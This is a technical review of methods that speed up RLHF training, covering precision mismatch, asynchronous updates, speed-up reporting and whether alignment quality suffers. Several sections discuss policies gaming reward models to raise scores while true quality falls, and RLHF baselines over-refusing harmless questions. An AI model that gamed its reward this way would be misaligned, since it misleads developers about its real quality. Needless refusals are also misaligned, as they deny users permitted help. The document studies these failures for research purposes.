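$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta)}{\pi_{\text{engine}}(\theta_{\text{old}})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{effect of updates}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{engine}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}.$$

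Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 20%, the training program gives it 19% with the same weights, and an update raises that to 21%. The update contributes a ratio of 21/19, or 1.105, the mismatch contributes 19/20, or 0.95, and the full ratio is 21/20, or 1.05. If the software computes the old probability with the training program, it uses 1.105 as the ratio and leaves the mismatch uncorrected.

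*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends switching the number format to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps about 11 significant binary digits, so both sums in the example give 258. The paper reports that using FP16 for both generation and training virtually eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable. FP16 covers a much narrower range of values, so very large or very small numbers need careful scaling. AReaL's runs used FP16, which might be one reason they tolerated such a high learning rate.

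*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) proposes making the two programs round at the same points. Other developers go further and try to make the programs' results identical to the last bit.

### Low-precision generation

Storing weights or the KV cache in 8 bits speeds up generation because the processor has less data to read, but it widens the gap between the token probabilities computed in generation and those computed by a training program that uses 16 bits. Unlike a 4-bit drafter in speculative decoding, which only proposes tokens, the rounded policy chooses them. Switching to FP16 can't remove the mismatch if generation stays at 8 bits, so developers have to correct for it or accept some bias.

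*FP8-RL* (2026) describes the usual corrections. Developers cap the ratio between the training program's probability and the engine's, as LlamaRL does for staleness, or leave out tokens or whole responses whose ratios are too extreme. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, a small rounding difference can also send a token to different weights and change its probability abruptly. One remedy is to record which weights the engine used and have the training program use the same ones.

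Numerical mismatch also complicates experiments on staleness. An old response differs from what the current policy would write because the policy has since been updated and because of numerical differences in the software, and the two effects multiply. A run that becomes unstable with slightly old responses may therefore have already been close to unstable because of the mismatch.

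## Do the time savings cost alignment quality?

Studies of faster training usually conclude that quality did not suffer, but the support for that conclusion can vary widely. In their survey, Gholipour and colleagues point out that some methods provably sample from the same policy as before. Speculative decoding is the main example. Other methods make a correct update towards a changed objective. ESPO, for instance, stops unpromising responses early and counts them as failures, with a 2.7% rate of stopping responses that would have succeeded. For most methods that skip prompts or select responses, the only evidence is that some score stayed about the same.

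An exact guarantee covers every property of the trained model, even unmeasured ones, but an observation covers only the score that was measured. That score was the training reward for DORA, a model-judged win rate for Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot, and accuracy on mathematics problems for most other methods.

### The cost of reaching a given quality

Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as $C(q)$, the cost of first reaching quality $q$. Suppose ordinary training takes 60 seconds per step, and a new method takes 30 but the policy learns less from each step.

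| Target win rate | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 steps, 6.7 hours | 600 steps, 5.0 hours |
| 55% | 1,000 steps, 16.7 hours | 2,300 steps, 19.2 hours |
| 58% | 1,500 steps, 25.0 hours | Never reached |

The new method is faster if the target is 50%, slower if it is 55%, and does not reach 58%. Time per step alone would make it look twice as fast. The survey therefore recommends reporting cost as a curve over several levels of quality.

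The size of the savings also depends on whether we measure elapsed time or processor-hours. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to write prompts that provoke toxic answers from another model. Synchronous training took 11.9 hours on one V100 processor, and their asynchronous system took 2.9 hours on 64. That is 4.1 times as fast, but it used 186 processor-hours instead of 12. With four processors, the same system took 1.7 hours and used 6.8 processor-hours, less than synchronous training on both measures. The survey suggests using processor-hours to compare methods tested on the same hardware.

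### What do published speed-ups measure?

The survey compared 80 methods. Fifty reported only a system gain, meaning that the same work ran faster or more cheaply. Seventeen reported only a learning gain, such as reaching the same accuracy with fewer responses. Twelve reported both, and one reported a gain without giving a number.

The other 68 may still have checked quality. The survey counts a learning gain only when a paper measures an improvement in efficiency, so a finding that final accuracy stayed the same doesn't qualify. The missing measurement hardly matters for speculative decoding, since the policy learns from the same distribution of responses. It matters more for systems that overlap generation with updates, because training on older responses can take more steps. Papers reported only a system gain for 15 of the 17 methods in that family, and only a learning gain for the other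 two.

The speed-ups are also hard to compare. StreamRL, an asynchronous system, was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as verl, but 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline its developers built. HybridFlow's speed-ups ranged from 1.53 to 20.57 times across its own configurations. Reports on 11 of the 80 methods didn't name the task.

Gholipour and colleagues therefore propose a minimum set of facts to report with any speed-up:

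- the baseline system and its version
- the part of the step that the researchers timed
- the unit of throughput
- whether the headline figure is a maximum or an average
- the hardware
- the task and the spread of response lengths
- whether the gain is in execution, learning or both
- the evidence about quality

For methods that skip or discard data, they also recommend a control that removes the same amount of data at random. These recommendations would make speed claims much easier to check, but they don't settle what counts as quality in RLHF, where no answer key exists.

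### Which savings can be combined?

Suppose a step takes 100 seconds, with 40 spent on productive work and 60 on waiting for stragglers. A better scheduler cuts the wait to 20 seconds, making the step 1.67 times as fast. Speculative decoding alone triples the speed of the stragglers, which also cuts the wait to 20 seconds. When the two are combined, speculative decoding can shorten only the 20 seconds of waiting that the scheduler leaves. The wait falls to about 7 seconds and the step takes 47, for a speed-up of 2.14. Multiplying the two separate speed-ups would give 2.78, or a step of 36 seconds, which is less than the 40 productive seconds that neither method shortens.

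Gholipour and colleagues sort the methods into seven families, which form 21 pairs. They found measurements of what one method adds to the other for only two pairs. Routing long responses separately made TailSieve 1.67 times as fast as its baseline, and adding speculative decoding raised that to 2.59 times. AReaL-Hex, which runs AReaL on a mixture of processor types, gave a further speed-up of 1.31 to 1.50 times on top of asynchronous training. Three more pairs have each been combined in one system, but their effects were not measured separately. The survey's conclusions about the other 16 pairs are predictions based on how the methods work.

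Some of the predicted conflicts only reduce the time saved. Asynchronous training makes drafts less likely to match the current policy, so speculative decoding saves less time, but the policy still checks every token. Other conflicts could affect what the policy learns. Low-precision generation and asynchronous training each need a correction to the importance ratio, and the two corrections multiply. Asynchronous training also adds further delay to stored responses that are already old, so an age limit chosen for synchronous training would be too loose.

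### Can equal rewards hide worse responses?

A reward model's score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, the kind of setup that Noukhovitch and colleagues later used. The researchers trained policies with PPO against smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model. Its score rose at first and later fell, following

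$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, chosen for illustration, the gold score is 1.68 at a KL divergence of 9, peaks at 1.79 near 20, and falls to 1.70 at 36 and 0.79 at 100. Policies at 9 and 36 would get similar gold scores, but further training would improve the first and harm the second. This is why an equal win rate at a higher KL divergence does not mean equal quality. It is also a reason to worry about the extra divergence that Noukhovitch and colleagues saw when they reused batches or trained on the best and worst of four responses.

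Equal training rewards are even weaker evidence, because a policy can get the same score in different ways. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 tokens, regardless of content. A 200-token answer with a true quality of 3 and a 300-token answer with a true quality of 2.5 would both score 4. A selection method that amplifies this bias could reach the usual reward on schedule while producing worse answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation experiments are more informative than most about answer quality, because they tested the policies with a separate gold model.

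Similar problems occur in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model. A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when policies trained against them.

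### How much divergence is too much?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of KL divergence to the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among responses, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1\%$, the second term is 8.7. Ten times as much data raises it only to 11.0. Permitting more divergence than that doesn't raise the limit on the gain, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

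The predicted relationship closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But those experiments picked the best of many responses or reweighted the starting policy's responses, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than picking the best response, so a KL limit of 8.7 can't serve as a target for RLHF.

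They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The divergence at which problems appear also varies between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a reward for variety, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a divergence that did not make models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters collapse. Higher divergence at the same win rate therefore suggests possible harm but does not prove it.

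The way researchers estimate it can also hide a loss of variety. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the starting model's perplexity on the trained policy's summaries, which measures how surprising that model finds them. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]}_{\text{surprise}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]\big)}_{\text{entropy}},$$

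and perplexity captures only the surprise. Suppose the starting model chooses evenly among 100 summaries. If training makes the policy write the same one every time, the KL divergence rises from 0 to 4.6, but the surprise is $\log 100 = 4.6$ both before and after. By this measure, the policy hasn't moved. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same estimate.

Asynchronous training also complicates the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares four ways of applying the penalty and explains that all of them give biased updates when the responses are off-policy. Only two remained stable in its asynchronous training runs on mathematics.

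### Win rates and averages

Most chat experiments use another language model to compare answers. These judges have biases, including a preference for the answer shown first or the one shown second, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders. A judge can still detect differences that reward and KL divergence miss. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) introduced an alternative to PPO that reached similar rewards at similar divergence, yet a model judge preferred its responses to PPO's. That comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, so it is weak evidence for the new method.

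Small tests are a more general problem. With 300 prompts and win rates near 55%, each rate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, two policies would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Detecting a 2-point loss would take about 4,800 prompts, or somewhat fewer if both policies are judged on the same prompts. A paper that finds no significant difference on a few hundred prompts has ruled out only a large loss. Human studies are usually even smaller. OPTune's, for example, used eight volunteers and 50 prompts.

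Averages can hide losses that matter for alignment. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the methods it tested, Safe-RLHF scored 0.318 for helpfulness and 0.550 for harmlessness, while BFPO scored 0.523 and 0.341. Their averages are almost identical, at 0.434 and 0.432, even though the Safe-RLHF model was much less helpful and much more harmless than the BFPO model.

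Rare failures are even easier to miss. If a policy gives no harmful answer to 300 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing RLHF systems with new human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, rather than relying on a high reward alone.

### Direct tests of alignment

A limited search found no study that measured harmlessness or refusals after asynchronous training. It did not cover honesty, or safety after selective or low-precision training, so studies of those may exist.

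The tests are not difficult to run. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* measured how often models refused harmless factual questions. Its own method, a cheaper alternative to RLHF, refused less often than the RLHF baselines, and the paper suggests that those baselines had over-optimised for harmlessness. Running the same test on a synchronous and an asynchronous policy would take little compute. At the generation speeds calculated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, one H100 could generate 5,000 answers of 300 tokens in about a minute, and a judge would then need to score them.

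There is more evidence on diversity, mostly from mathematics. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, making one, two or four updates from each batch of responses. With the usual clipping, more updates per batch made the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fall faster. More updates also raised the training reward, so reusing responses would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only the reward. But average accuracy on new mathematics problems improved by less than 1%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell, both in mathematics and on tests of other skills.

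When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy rose during training instead of falling, and more updates per batch made it rise faster. *BAPO*'s finding that older responses speed up the loss of variety may therefore also depend on the clipping rule.

Jin and colleagues also tested calibration, which is related to honesty because a well-calibrated model is less confident when it is wrong. GRPO made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect solutions, and narrowed the difference in confidence between the two. The effect was worse in runs that lost more entropy. The experiment varied how strongly the training objective rewarded entropy but not how often responses were reused, so it links reuse to poor calibration only indirectly.

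In their experiments with toxic prompts, Bartoldson and colleagues measured diversity after asynchronous training by the average distance between the prompts the trained model wrote. A higher number means more variety.

| Model | Training | Diversity | Toxic answers provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Synchronous, 1 processor | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| | Asynchronous, 4 processors | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| | Asynchronous, 64 processors | 0.49 | 97.6% |
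| Llama 3.2 1B | Synchronous, 1 processor | 0.32 | 100.0% |
| | Asynchronous, 8 processors | 0.35 | 98.1% |
| | Asynchronous, 8 processors, larger store of old responses | 0.37 | 94.8% |

Diversity fell with GPT-2 but rose slightly with Llama. The synchronous and asynchronous runs also used different hardware. The goal of the training was to provoke toxic answers, so the last column measures success at that task, not whether asynchronous training makes a chatbot less safe.

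### How far do results from mathematics carry over?

Many of these findings probably apply to RLHF. The guarantee behind speculative decoding doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Stale responses distort the policy gradient in the same way whether a checker or a reward model scores them. Chat responses are also usually shorter, which makes the importance ratios for whole responses less extreme. Jin and colleagues also found that the training reward can improve much more than test performance even with an answer checker, so mathematics experiments can reveal some of the problems that RLHF developers worry about.

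The few experiments with learned rewards are also encouraging. Bartoldson and colleagues' asynchronous method matched PPO's 86% win rate at almost the same perplexity on the summarisation task that Noukhovitch and colleagues used. But the method depended on a steady supply of recent responses. In a separate test, the win rate was 82% when half of the training data came from the latest batch of responses and 67% when only 40% did.

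The main argument against relying on results from mathematics is that the tests there measure the same thing as the rewards. If a time-saving method harms a policy that learns from an answer checker, accuracy on new problems will probably fall and the researchers will notice. In RLHF, a harmed policy can earn a higher reward by exploiting more of the reward model's errors. Lambert notes that preference training often relies on such imperfect stand-ins for the true objective and on noisier data. Lanchantin and colleagues' results with rarely refreshed responses, for example, did not carry over from mathematics to everyday requests.

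The evidence is also narrow. Of the 29 methods with a measured learning gain in Gholipour and colleagues' survey, 23 used only single-turn tasks with a checkable answer. *Stable Asynchrony* reports stable training with responses 128 steps old, but its tasks were mathematics and general reasoning. Losing variety may do little harm when a problem has one right answer, but it matters more when users ask for advice or a story.

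Methods that leave the training distribution unchanged should therefore preserve quality in RLHF too. Success in mathematics is a good reason to try methods that use older or selected responses in RLHF, but it is almost no evidence of whether the resulting chatbot will refuse the right requests or admit what it doesn't know.
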